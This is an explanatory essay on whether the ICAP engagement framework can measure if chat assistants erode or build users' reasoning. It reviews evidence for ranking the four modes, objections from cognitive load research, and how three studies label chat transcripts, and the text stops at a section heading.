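# Can the ICAP engagement scale measure whether chat assistants erode or build users' reasoning?

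## The four modes of engagement and the question about chat assistants

ICAP is a framework from educational psychology that classifies what learners visibly do while they study. It is named for four modes of engagement, Interactive, Constructive, Active and Passive, in descending order of how much learning each should produce. Michelene Chi of Arizona State University published a preliminary version in 2009, and Chi and Wylie (2014) developed it fully in *The ICAP Framework*. They wrote for teachers, who kept hearing that "active learning" beats lectures but had few criteria for telling which activities counted as active learning. Since 2025, researchers have applied the scale to logs of people's conversations with AI tutors and general chat assistants. If the labels work there, they might help settle whether an assistant leaves its users better or worse at reasoning for themselves.

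Suppose two people have the same physics puzzle. A boat carrying an iron anchor floats in a small pond, and someone throws the anchor overboard. Does the water level rise, fall or stay where it was? Carl pastes the puzzle into a chat assistant and asks for the answer. Ines writes that she thinks the level stays the same, since the pond holds up the anchor either way, and asks where her reasoning fails. (The level falls. An anchor on board pushes aside its own weight in water; on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, which for iron comes to far less.)

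Ines's message contains an explanation, though a wrong one, and Carl's contains none. She was probably thinking and he probably wasn't, but we can't be sure from the messages alone. Carl may have already spent twenty minutes on the puzzle and want to check his result, and Ines may have copied her explanation from a classmate. We also can't tell from the messages how either of them would do on a similar puzzle next month without an assistant.

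### What the modes are

Chi and Wylie define each mode by observable behaviour. Their examples of a student reading a text show the differences most simply.

| Mode | What the learner does | Example while reading a text |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information and does nothing else visible with it | Reads silently |
| Active | Selects, repeats or manipulates the given material without adding ideas to it | Underlines or highlights sentences |
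| Constructive | Produces ideas, explanations or inferences that go beyond the material | Explains the text to herself, or takes notes in her own words |
| Interactive | Exchanges constructive contributions with a partner, each building on the other's | Asks and answers comprehension questions with a partner |

"Active" in ICAP sets a lower bar than it does in "active learning". It covers underlining, copying out a solution step, rewinding a video and picking an answer from a menu. Doing something physical is not always enough, though. Chi and Wylie put reading a whole passage aloud closer to Passive, because the reader has not focused on any particular part of it.

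The line between Active and Constructive matters most in practice. Chi and Boucher, in *Applying the ICAP Framework to Improve Classroom Learning*, put the biggest gain in learning at that step. Work is Constructive if it adds an idea that was not in the learner's materials, and Chi and Boucher stress that the idea need not be new to the world. A physics student who draws a force diagram for a worked example that lacks one is being Constructive, while a student who copies a diagram already on the page is being Active. Someone who "explains" a sentence by repeating it word for word is also only Active. Neither definition requires the idea to be correct, so Ines's mistaken account of the anchor qualifies as Constructive.

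In Chi and Wylie's Interactive mode, both partners' contributions must be mainly constructive, and the partners must take turns often enough to adjust to each other. Two students who give each other short lectures don't meet this standard, nor does a pair in which one person reasons and the other only agrees. The person who only agrees is classed as Active. Chi and Wylie count a computer agent as a partner if its replies address the content, whereas Chi and Boucher later describe the mode as students working together. The mode is awkward to apply to chat assistants. Turn-taking is built into a chat window, so it is not evidence of Interactive engagement, and the assistant can contribute substantive content even when the user doesn't. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which applies ICAP-style labels to everyday conversations with an assistant, drops Interactive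 as a label for single messages largely for this reason.

The mode depends on what the learner does, not on the task. Someone can read a solution to the pond puzzle (Passive), copy its key sentence into a notebook (Active), work out what would happen with a wooden anchor that floats (Constructive), or debate the puzzle with a friend who has a different theory (Interactive). A teacher who assigns a summary intends a Constructive activity, but a student who just deletes some sentences and keeps the rest is doing an Active one. Chi and Wylie say problem solving is one of the hardest activities to classify. A student who plugs numbers into a familiar formula is in the Active mode, and one who rederives the formula for an unfamiliar case is in the Constructive mode, but both may hand in the same answer.

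This independence means that a coder can in principle apply the scale to a conversation about anything. It also means that the form of a message is weak evidence of its mode of engagement. Chi and Wylie list asking questions among the Constructive activities, but much of what people type to an assistant is a question or a request, and clearly not all of it contains an idea. The coder therefore has to check whether each message does.

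### Why transcripts appeal to researchers

Chat platforms record conversations automatically, so the easiest thing to measure is the number of messages. Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Dialogue to Task* that this count is a poor guide, because many messages may mean that a student is reasoning step by step or that she keeps asking for answers. If Carl asks for twelve solutions and Ines sends twelve revisions of her theory, their totals match. On the university platform in the study, students could also press a button to send a ready-written request, which added a message to the log without the student writing anything. Casually reading the whole thread can also mislead, because an elaborate reply from the assistant can make a conversation look thoughtful when the student contributed almost nothing.

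Researchers use ICAP to classify what the user adds to an exchange. They can apply it after the fact, to thousands of conversations, without giving anyone a test or a questionnaire. That is an advantage over surveys of motivation and satisfaction, which record how people feel about a tool but not what they did with it.

The scale is convenient because Chi and her co-authors openly use behaviour as a proxy for thinking, which nobody can see. They claim only that the proxy is right more often than not. A student who sits still through a lecture is probably just taking it in, though she may be explaining every step to herself. MIT's *ICAP Table* (2023), a summary for teachers, also calls overt action a practical approximation. That approximation is adequate for a teacher choosing between two classroom exercises, but less clearly adequate for judging an assistant's effect on a person's mind.

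### Offloading, over-reliance and skill erosion

The worry that assistants make people think less runs together several conditions that can occur apart.

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. This definition does not imply harm. Setting a reminder need not make a person's memory worse, and *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on such reminders, concludes that they are highly effective. Offloading can also accompany good learning. Chi and Wylie recommend drawing a large concept map on paper because it is hard to hold one in the head, and they class drawing a concept map as a Constructive activity. An activity can therefore rank high on the ICAP scale and still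 involve offloading.

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would have been better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, as distinct from trust, which is a feeling. Over-reliance can happen without offloading. For example, a man types a colleague's surname correctly, then accepts a spell-checker's incorrect suggestion. He has over-relied on the spell-checker even though he had done the whole task himself, and his ability to spell is no worse the next day.

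To detect over-reliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions with an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands one step to a tool such as a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the two as separate quantities, the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts and the share of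 the mental work that the tool does.

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the assistant. Skill erosion is unaided performance that is worse than it would have been had the person never used the assistant. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites research that links habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. For example, a driver might follow correct directions for ten years and then, when her phone dies, get lost on roads she would have known if she had found her own way. She did not over-rely on the directions, because they were never wrong. Her past offloading caused the loss of skill, but someone who watched only the drive without the phone would see no offloading.

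The words "than it would have been" make this definition wider than some others. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the decline of a skill the learner already had. Suppose a student's unaided score rises from 50 to 60 over a term with an assistant, but would have risen to 70 without one. She has not lost any skill she had, and tests before and after the term would show an improvement, but by the wider definition the assistant left her ten points worse off. Only a comparison with similar students who worked without the assistant could reveal that difference.

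Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced endoscopists found adenomas (precancerous growths) in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that this result remains contested because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the study followed only nineteen doctors, and other measures that should have fallen with a real loss of skill showed no significant decline.

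Losing some of a skill is not always a serious harm. Ibrahim and colleagues accept slower mental arithmetic as a small loss in exchange for calculators, which are highly reliable and replace a narrow ability. They worry more about assistants because these affect writing, judgement and critical reasoning all at once, and are not yet reliable across that range.

### From a message to a lasting skill

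One could study skill erosion without reading a single conversation, by assuming that all use of AI has the same effect. Lambiotte's mathematical model of a population adopting AI does this. Each person has a skill $s$ between 0 and 1, the quality of the work they can do alone, and it changes over time according to how they work:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \lambda_H (1 - s) \ \text{ without AI}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -\lambda_A s \ \text{ with AI}.$$

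Practice pulls skill up towards 1 at the rate $\lambda_H$, and reliance on AI lets it decay towards 0 at the rate $\lambda_A$. This is a reasonable simplification for finding out when a whole population gets locked in to a tool, which is Lambiotte's purpose. But it gives Carl and Ines the same rate of decay for every hour they spend with the assistant. Anyone who labels transcripts to measure erosion is assuming instead that the rate depends on what the user does in the conversation, and that some kinds of use increase skill.

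There is some evidence to support this bet. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites evidence that free access to a general-purpose assistant can raise performance while people have it and lower their unaided performance afterwards, whereas assistance designed to keep learners thinking avoids much of the harm. So how an assistant helps seems to matter. But an ICAP label may not capture the differences that matter, and drawing a conclusion about Ines's lasting ability from her message requires four separate inferences.

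1. From message to label. A human coder, or a language model working from written rules (an LLM judge), has to decide that the message is Constructive, and other coders have to reach the same verdict. They must work from what Ines contributed and set aside what the assistant wrote.

2. From label to thinking. The explanation has to reflect reasoning that Ines did. In a classroom the usual slip is to underrate a quiet student. Chat adds an easy way to overrate one, since pasted text can look exactly like an idea of the user's own.

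3. From thinking to learning. Working out an explanation has to leave Ines knowing more than reading the answer would have. Laboratory and classroom studies mostly support this for lessons, though the advantage tends to appear on demanding questions and to vanish on easy ones. For Ines a fair test would be a related puzzle, such as what happens to the water in a glass when an ice cube with a pebble frozen inside it melts.

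4. From learning to lasting unaided ability. Ines has to be able to solve such puzzles weeks later with the assistant closed. To credit the assistant with the gain, one must also know how she would have done without it. She might have found her own mistake after another ten minutes, and remembered it longer.

Success at one step is not evidence of success at later steps. Coders can agree perfectly that a message is Constructive even though the user copied it from a website. A student can also learn a good deal from a conversation and still end up behind where she would have been on her own.

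## Why higher modes should produce more learning, and how well the ordering holds

Two students can have the same correct sentence about the pond in their notes, one because she read it and the other because she worked it out. ICAP's central prediction is that the second student has learned more. Chi and Wylie support it by explaining how each mode changes a learner's knowledge and by reviewing experiments. There is good evidence that Constructive work usually produces more learning than Passive work in lessons, and fairly good evidence that it produces more than Active work. There is weaker evidence that Interactive work produces more than Constructive work done alone. The order can also reverse when the material is too hard for the learner.

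### From storing to inferring together

On this account, passive learners store new information without connecting it to what they already know. Chi and Wylie give the example of a student who had read about blood clotting. When a researcher asked how a cut heals, she recited the text's explanation of platelets and scabs. When the researcher asked for her own theory, she said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Reading the text had not changed her old belief. Such a student can recall the material if a question closely matches the way she first learned it, which is enough for learning to use a cash machine.

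Highlighting a sentence or copying a solution step does a little more. It draws the learner's attention to one part of the material and brings related knowledge to mind. The new information then fills gaps in that knowledge, which Chi and Wylie call integrating. A learner in the Active mode should be able to apply what she learned to problems similar to the ones she studied.

In the Constructive mode, learners infer something the material does not state, perhaps by comparing two cases, justifying a step or revising a belief that no longer fits. For example, students who explain a biology text to themselves may replace the idea that blood travels in a single loop with the correct double loop. Knowledge reorganised in this way should transfer to unfamiliar problems.

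In the Interactive mode, two people draw inferences together, each building on the other's. Chi and Wylie expect this mode to produce the deepest understanding, and sometimes ideas that neither partner could have produced alone.

In the pond puzzle, a student who has only stored the answer can say "it falls" when she meets the same puzzle again. If she has integrated the answer with what she knows about floating, she should also answer correctly when a cannonball replaces the anchor. If she has inferred the reason, she should be able to work out what happens to the water level in a glass when an ice cube with a pebble frozen inside it melts, even though nothing goes overboard. Now suppose Ines works with a friend. Ines points out that floating cargo pushes aside its own weight in water, the friend adds that sunken cargo pushes aside only its own volume, and Ines concludes that the level drops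 only for cargo denser than water, a rule neither of them started with.

Chi and Wylie use "application" to mean something close to near transfer, which is doing better on a later item that tests the same skill. They say Active work can be enough for that. A student who gets the next question right, whether it comes from a textbook or an AI tutor, has therefore not yet shown the kind of learning that distinguishes the Constructive mode.

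These processes are hypothetical, and Chi and Wylie acknowledge that they have run no studies to verify that storing, integrating and inferring take place in the modes they assign them to. Their prediction requires that the four processes differ, but not that every description is correct. They can also reach the same order from behaviour alone, because each higher mode includes the ones below it. A student cannot draw a diagram without manipulating something, or underline a sentence without looking at it. This second argument is weaker when study time is short, because a student who spends ten minutes explaining one paragraph has ten fewer minutes to read the rest.

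### Which modes researchers have compared directly

The review contains one experiment with all four modes. Menekse, Stump and colleagues (2013) had undergraduates read a short background passage on materials science and then gave each group a different activity. The Passive group read a text, and the Active group read it and highlighted the important sentences. The Constructive group interpreted a graph of the same information without seeing the text, and the Interactive group interpreted that graph in pairs. Chi and Wylie report that learning, measured by tests before and after, improved by around 8% to 10% from each mode to the next. The four groups did equally well on easy multiple-choice questions.

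The result fits the predicted order, but the groups differed in more than their mode. The two lower groups studied a text and the two higher groups a graph, so the graph itself may explain part of the largest gain from one mode to the next. *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework* (Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2023) also points out that the Passive group had to read aloud, which kept them from going back over difficult passages as people ordinarily do. This weakened the Passive condition and so makes the other modes look better by comparison.

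The experiment had 120 participants. Menekse's team also ran a classroom study with 42 engineering students, who worked in different modes on different days. In that study, the difference between Interactive and Constructive work was negligible and not statistically significant. As Thurn and colleagues point out, each day also covered different content, so a mode could seem more effective because its topic was easier.

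Two other studies in Chi and Wylie's review span three modes. Coleman, Brown and Rivkin (1997) put students in groups of three to learn evolutionary biology, with one listening, one summarising and one explaining. Scores rose in that order on two tests of near transfer and one of far transfer, which required students to apply the knowledge to more distant problems. In Gobert and Clement (1999), students who drew diagrams from a text on plate tectonics did better than those who wrote summaries, who in turn did better than those who only read.

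The remaining studies compare two modes at a time. Chi and Wylie sorted them by activity (note taking, concept mapping and self-explaining) and made a separate list of classroom studies. A few studies appear in both columns below.

| Prediction | Direct comparisons within the three activities | Examples from classrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Active beats Passive | In all three | Completing a partial outline beat receiving a near-verbatim lecture transcript |
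| Constructive beats Passive | In all three, and with the most studies | Building concept maps beat whole-class discussion |
| Constructive beats Active | In note taking and concept mapping | Solving problems with added prompts or comparisons beat solving alone |
| Interactive beats Passive | In concept mapping only | Cooperative groups beat traditional lectures |
| Interactive beats Active | In none | Peer tutoring beat filling in guided notes |
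| Interactive beats Constructive | In all three, but with no difference in learning for note taking | Explaining with feedback from peers beat explaining without it |

Every pair of modes has been compared directly in some study, but no study tested all four modes with any of the three activities. For note taking, the full sequence is inferred from separate studies with different students, materials and tests. Underlining beat plain reading in one study, and free-form notes beat cutting and pasting in another. In a third, students who took notes together wrote better notes than those who worked alone, but the sample was too small to detect a difference in learning.

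Some of these results are also weak evidence of what students can later do alone. In one study, pairs of students who explained physics examples to each other inside a tutoring program finished more problems, made fewer errors and asked for fewer hints than students who explained alone, but this was while the program was helping them. In the comparison of Constructive with Passive note taking, students chose whether to take notes. Those who did solved problems better, but perhaps better students take more notes. In the concept-mapping study that supports ranking Constructive above Active work, students who wrote their own labels for the links produced more accurate and complex maps than students who chose labels from a list, but the maps don't show how much the students remembered afterwards.

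Outside the review, *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure* used ICAP to analyse how young students worked together on problems. In productive failure, students attempt a problem before they receive instruction on it. ICAP predicts that interactive processes will have the strongest relationship with learning, but the study found no clear advantage for them.

Another problem is that Chi and Wylie, in their review, had to assign modes to conditions that other researchers had designed for other purposes, in studies whose results were already known. They count whole-class discussion as Passive because most students only listen, and ordinary problem solving as Active because they assume students are plugging numbers into formulas. Both choices are reasonable, but another reader could classify these activities differently.

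In one experiment, college students either explained or repeated each sentence about the circulatory system, and those who explained remembered more. Chi and Wylie call the repetition Active in their text, but their table lists the study as a comparison with Passive. The classification matters because the table lists no other direct evidence that self-explaining, a Constructive activity, produces more learning than an Active one.

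Thurn and colleagues add that Chi and Wylie describe their own review as selective, and that it covers only research that supports the framework. Such studies can show that the order sometimes holds, but not how often it fails.

### Lessons outside the laboratory

In 2014 Chi and Wylie were optimistic about applying the scale. Small workshops suggested that teachers could understand it and design lessons with it. *Translating the ICAP Theory of Cognitive Engagement Into Practice* (Chi, Adams and colleagues, 2018) then reported on a five-year project with schoolteachers, who learned about ICAP from an online module. The researchers checked the teachers' understanding, their lesson plans and how faithfully they taught those plans. They also recorded what the students did and tested them before and after.

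*Putting ICAP to the test* (Wekerle, Daumiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that teachers had minimal success in designing Constructive and Interactive activities. They tended to fall back on directives and worksheet questions that had students label or match things, which is Active work. Even so, students learned significantly more in the Constructive lessons than in the Active ones. This is useful support for ranking Constructive above Active, because it comes from teachers' own lessons and not from an activity designed in a laboratory. The study is a poor test of whether Interactive work produces more learning than Constructive work, since the teachers struggled both to design Interactive work and to get students to do it. Getting both students in a pair to contribute ideas and build on each other's is harder than pairing them up.

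Wekerle and colleagues looked for the same order in university courses that used digital technology. Teachers at the University of Augsburg listed what their students had done in each session and for how long, and two coders sorted the activities into modes. Students rated statements such as "I have learned a lot in today's session". The analysis covered 3,820 ratings of 170 sessions. Sessions with more Interactive time had slightly higher ratings (standardised coefficient of 0.11), while the coefficients for the other three modes were close to zero and not statistically significant. Wekerle and colleagues did not find the predicted advantage of Constructive and Interactive activities over Passive and Active ones.

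I would not read this as strong evidence against the order.

 

In an average 80-minute session, students spent about 42 minutes on Passive digital activities and only three on Constructive ones, so the study has little data on Constructive activities. It also relied on ratings of how much students felt they had learned, without testing them. The study does show that real lessons mix activities. Teachers reported about three per session, so the effect of one may depend on what came before it. Wekerle and colleagues also cite a study of an online course's discussion forum, which is closer to chat than a lecture hall is. In that forum, Constructive and Interactive contributions were associated with larger gains in knowledge than Active ones.

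Objective tests look better for the framework. Sailer, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning activities in technology-enhanced learning*, collected 45 results from 28 meta-analyses that compared university teaching with and without digital technology. They left out students' self-assessments and coded the mode of each teaching condition. For 25 of the results they could pool the effects using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average scores in units of the scores' standard deviation $s$ (with a small-sample correction):

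$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{with technology}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without technology}}}{s}$$

When technology moved students from a shallow mode (Passive or Active) to a deep one (Constructive or Interactive), the pooled effect was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average student with the technology ahead of about 80% of those without it. A move within the shallow pair or within the deep pair had an effect of only 0.15. Technology that left the mode unchanged and added no support made practically no difference (0.01).

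These numbers fit Chi's view that the largest gain comes between Active and Constructive. But the 0.15 is almost no evidence about Interactive work, because very precise estimates from lectures with and without clickers dominate it. The only result that compared Constructive with Interactive work was a large 1.20, for writing in language classes. It compared classes without technology to classes with peer feedback through collaborative software, so the technology and the feedback changed along with the mode.

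Sailer and colleagues also found an effect of 0.46 when the mode stayed the same but the technology added support, such as corrective feedback or hints. They isolated the effect of support only in these comparisons. Some of the technologies behind the 0.85, including intelligent tutoring systems, also provide support, so better help may explain part of that larger effect. The 0.46 also matters for labelling conversations, because two students in the same mode can learn quite different amounts if one has better help.

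Broader research on active learning can't settle the order, because it groups lessons by teaching practice rather than by ICAP mode. *The Impact of Active Learning on Student Course Performance in STEM*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, covers studies from 2010 to 2016 that compared active learning with lecturing in the same undergraduate course on identical assessments. Every type of active learning had a positive effect except worksheets and studio classes. A worksheet can ask students to copy definitions or to derive a formula, so the worksheet result isn't evidence for or against any mode. Low-intensity use also had no positive effect, and the benefits were clearest when activities filled more than a third of class time, which suggests that occasional activity may not be enough, whatever its mode.

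### When more effort teaches less

A laboratory experiment at the University of Georgia found nearly the reverse of the predicted order. It randomly assigned 161 undergraduates to the four modes to learn from a text about theories of decision-making, then tested their comprehension and their ability to draw inferences. The Passive group did best, followed by the Active, Interactive and Constructive groups. Even the advantage of Constructive over Passive, the best-supported pair in Chi and Wylie's review, was reversed. Students' previous courses, a rough measure of prior knowledge, predicted their scores. Measures of the learning process suggested that mental load and task difficulty had interfered.

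Cognitive load theory offers an explanation. John Sweller and others based it on the observation that people can hold only a little in working memory at once. A learner who has to search for an approach, keep track of unfamiliar terms and compose an explanation may have no capacity left for the idea she is supposed to learn. Researchers who use the theory usually advise removing unnecessary demands, for example by putting a diagram and its text together so the reader doesn't have to look back and forth.

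Chi and Wylie recognise that they seem to predict the opposite, that students should learn more as they move up the scale and the work takes more effort. They cite McEldoon (2014), in which students learned a statistical method from worked examples. Students who generated their own intermediate values and explanations reported a higher load than those who filled in final values and copied or paraphrased explanations. They also learned more, but in only one of the lessons.

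The two theories agree when the extra effort goes into the idea itself, such as explaining why a step follows. Load theorists call this germane load. The theories differ on learners who can't yet do the explaining. Someone who knows that floating objects push aside their own weight in water can probably work out the pond puzzle and gain from the attempt. Someone who has never heard of this may learn less from twenty minutes of guessing than from reading a clear paragraph.

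This underlies one of Thurn and colleagues' two main objections, that no single order of modes suits every learner and every stage of learning. They cite algebra experiments with sixth-graders in which direct instruction produced better results than carefully designed self-study materials, although the self-study students were more Active and Constructive. Beginners in particular benefit from guidance, and an observer trained in ICAP might rate a lesson lower for providing it. Wekerle and colleagues describe two studies in which students learned more when they saw a worked example before each problem than when they tried the problem first, especially if they knew little at the start. The recommended sequence therefore begins with a Passive step, which makes the Constructive step possible.

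Prior knowledge doesn't always have this effect. In one concept-mapping study in Chi and Wylie's review, adding concept maps to a lecture helped with higher-level material and helped students with low prior knowledge. Low prior knowledge is probably not a handicap by itself. The student needs to know enough, or get enough help, to draw the inference the activity requires.

Chi and Wylie had already conceded much of this in 2014. They wrote that the order may fail where students lack the concepts to reach a deeper understanding. Their example is emergence, in which the combined behaviour of many molecules produces a large-scale pattern. Students who answered prompts about it learned how individual molecules behave but not how they produce the pattern. The order may also fail where there is nothing deeper to infer. English learners who chose both the right article ("a", "an", "the" or none)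 and the rule behind it learned no more than those who chose only the article. Many of the rules are arbitrary, so thinking harder about them doesn't help much. Chi and Wylie note that both tasks may have been Active, which could also explain the result.

They also caution that a test of simple recall can hide a real difference between modes. For example, prompting students to explain geometry solutions did not improve their scores on questions that were easy to guess, but significantly improved them on harder questions and transfer problems. This cannot fully explain the Georgia result, because that experiment included a test of inference and the Constructive group still came last.

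Learning can also differ between tasks within one mode. In one study, sixth-graders worked in pairs on the same set of projectile paths. Some pairs had to invent a single method for predicting where the projectile would land, and the others had to compare and contrast the cases. The inventing pairs learned more, but the ICAP label doesn't capture this difference because both tasks count as Interactive. All of the inventing pairs wrote statements that connected three features, such as speed, height and distance, while only 10% of the comparing pairs did.

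Chi and Wylie argue that good guidance often moves a learner up the scale. A human tutor who says "So, it's kind of leaving out the lungs there?" points to the gap and leaves the student to fill it, whereas a question that needs only a yes or no gets an Active reply. On this view, direct instruction is compatible with Constructive work, because a scaffold (help that leaves part of the reasoning to the learner) reduces the load but still leaves the learner to make the inference. This fits the benefit Sailer and colleagues found for support within a mode, but it also means that a teacher can't tell from the mode alone how much help to give, or when.

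### What behaviour reveals about thinking

Thurn and colleagues' other main objection, which applies even where the order holds, is that learning depends on what students think, and what they visibly do is an unreliable guide to their thinking. A student copying examples from the board looks Active but may not be thinking about them. Another student who writes nothing but listens to the teacher explain why the examples matter can learn more. Similarly, an observer would classify two students silently watching the same video as Passive, even if one of them is looking for an event that explains a key concept. Thurn and colleagues add that defining Active by physical movement creates a barrier to including students with disabilities.

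Chi and Wylie had already conceded that a student who is silently listening or only underlining may be thinking deeply. Chi and Boucher repeated this point in a chapter from May 2023, several months before Thurn and colleagues published their critique. Chi's group does not appear to have published a direct reply.

The disagreement is about how often the proxy fails and how people use it. Thurn and colleagues complain that researchers who apply ICAP tend to forget the caveat and treat behaviour as if it were thinking. An error rate that is acceptable for planning a lesson may be too high for judging one student. If a teacher sets a Constructive task and it engages most of the class, the lesson has probably gone well, even if three students copied their answers. But a researcher who wants to know whether one particular student reasoned can't overlook those three, because that student may be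 one of them.

Chi and Wylie's remedy is to examine what students produce. Suppose a teacher asks for a concept map and supplies six concepts. Students who use only those six have probably done Active work, while students who add their own have done something more Constructive. This partly answers the objection, because the teacher is looking for ideas and not just movement. The method suits written conversation better than a lecture, where most students produce nothing to examine, but a chat log may not show where an idea came from.

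Thurn and colleagues find this inadequate too. They say that the framework leaves unclear when teachers should check students' work, and that teachers set learning tasks to help students learn, not to diagnose what they know. A student can add four new concepts to a map and misunderstand all of them. Thurn and colleagues instead recommend formative assessment, in which teachers design regular checks of understanding before, during and after instruction and use the results to adjust their teaching. An ordinary conversation with an assistant includes no such check unless someone builds one in.

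## How a chat transcript is given an ICAP label

Researchers who label chat logs have only text to work from, and they mostly follow the same procedure. They separate the user's words from the assistant's, choose whether to label single messages (turns) or whole conversations (threads), and write rules for each ICAP mode. People then label a sample by those rules, and the researchers adjust an LLM judge until it agrees with those labels well enough. They then run the judge on the full log and check some of the results.

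Three studies have given ICAP labels to chat transcripts. Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, labelled conversations between American school students and Khanmigo, the AI maths tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy. Zhuang and colleagues labelled university students' conversations with three AI companions, which helped them write practice materials, review classmates' materials and answer practice questions. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* covers public logs of people using general assistants for coding and writing. All three studies start from Chi and Wylie's modes, but their rules differ enough that the same conversation can get different labels.

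### Whose words, and how many of them

Weatherholtz and colleagues print two sample conversations about the same problem, which uses a table of banana prices. In the first, the student types "help" and then answers the tutor's questions with a few words or a number at a time. In the second, the student restates the table, divides the wrong way round, accepts a correction, then picks the right options and explains why they are right. The first conversation counts as Active and the second as Constructive. The tutor's messages are similar in both, so it would be hard to tell from them alone which student had reasoned.

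Coders therefore judge the student's messages and use the assistant's for context. Zhuang and colleagues also read the assistant's replies to see whether the student used anything from them. Their platform recorded which messages students had typed and which they had sent by pressing a button. Logs from general assistants don't usually mark text the user pasted in, so this first step is less reliable with those logs.

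The banana example also shows how easily a coder can underrate a terse student. The tutor asked how they could use the table to find the missing values, and the first student proposed finding the price of one pound. This was arguably the student's own idea, and Chi and Wylie require nothing more for Constructive. In a subset of the Khan Academy data, the median student message was one word long in Passive threads, four in Active threads and about ten in Constructive threads. Some of this pattern is natural because longer messages have more room for reasoning, but a judge could also be giving higher labels to longer messages because of their length. The coding rules in *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* forbid inferring Constructive engagement from length alone.

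The three studies also label different units. Weatherholtz and colleagues give each thread the mode that best describes the student's messages overall. Their judge rates the thread from 1 to 10, where 2 to 4 is Passive, 5 to 7 Active and 8 to 10 Constructive, and counts the student's turns in each mode. Zhuang and colleagues give each thread the highest mode with clear evidence, so one good explanation can raise the label of a thread of otherwise routine requests. The study of everyday use labels each user turn separately.

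### Where the rules disagree

A user who reads a reply and closes the window is Passive in Chi and Wylie's sense, but leaves no message to label. All three studies therefore use "Passive" for messages with little content, though they don't all apply it to the same messages.

| What the user writes | Weatherholtz and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* |
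|---|---|---|---|
| A bare opening request for help | Passive | Passive | Probably no engagement |
| "Yes" or "thanks" | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| An answer to a question, without reasons | Active, or Passive if it is a guess | Active | Active |
| A specific question about the content, without reasons | Can count as Constructive | Active | Usually Active |
| An explanation, inference or test of an idea | Constructive | Constructive | Constructive |
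| Ideas that build on the replies over several turns | Constructive | Interactive | Constructive at each such turn |

Even the simplest of these rows departs from the original framework, in which Chi and Wylie class a yes-or-no reply as Active. Calling such a reply Passive seems reasonable in a chat, though, because "yes" may mean only that the user wants the assistant to continue.

Chi and Wylie count questions as Constructive partly because a learner may have to work out what she does and doesn't understand before she can ask one. This reasoning suits a lecture, where a student can sit through the hour without asking anything. It suits chat less well, because a user has to ask for something to get any reply.

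Weatherholtz and colleagues stay closer to the original. Their instructions to the judge list "How is a diamond different from a square?" as a sign of Constructive engagement. Zhuang and colleagues describe a student who asks how increased spending influences economic growth, and they code the thread as Active because the student offers no reasoning. The two questions are about equally specific, but they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between Active and Constructive, which Chi and Boucher consider the most important for learning.

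The everyday-use study classifies questions by Chi and Wylie's main criterion, whether the learner has added an idea, regardless of whether the sentence ends in a question mark. A programmer who asks for an answer in the form of a command is Active. One who asks whether a particular fault would still occur if a stored value expired earlier is Constructive, because the question tests a consequence of the previous explanation.

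### Whether an assistant can be a partner

The studies disagree most openly about the Interactive mode. Weatherholtz and colleagues omit it because they reserve the label for peers who build knowledge together, and a student talking to Khanmigo is a novice consulting an expert. They code only what the student contributes, because the tutor will supply constructive content whatever the student does.

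This is stricter than Chi and Wylie's 2014 definition, which allows computer agents, teachers and parents as partners, so a gap in knowledge doesn't rule a partner out. But Weatherholtz and colleagues thank Chi for feedback on their rules, and her later description of the mode is closer to their rules. The 2014 text alone isn't enough to decide which version is right.

*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* leaves out Interactive for a different reason, namely that every chat involves turn-taking. This is a good reason in a study that labels turns but a weaker one in a study that labels threads, because a coder who reads a whole conversation can see whether the user's later ideas depend on earlier replies.

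Zhuang and colleagues reserve the mode for that situation. They require sustained uptake across the thread, not just frequent exchanges. But their signs of uptake include applying the AI's suggestions and revising after feedback, which a student can do without adding an idea.

The coders' own example shows the difficulty. A student asks an AI to review a multiple-choice question about error prevention in software, and the AI suggests two wording changes. The student says they have made both and asks whether the question is now better or worse. After another reply, the student says the new version has fewer negatives and a more plausible wrong answer, and asks again. The coders call this Interactive because the student repeatedly applied the feedback and refined the question.

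The student's last message contains some reasoning, but the first two contain almost none, so the student doesn't meet Chi and Wylie's rule that both partners' messages be mainly constructive. Most of the evidence is in the revisions, which the student made outside the chat window and which appear in the thread only because the AI quotes them. Under the everyday-use rules, applying a suggestion is Active. Interactive in this scheme can therefore mean either that a student developed an idea with the AI or that a student carefully did what the AI recommended, a major difference if the concern is whether people still reason for themselves.

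### One conversation, three results

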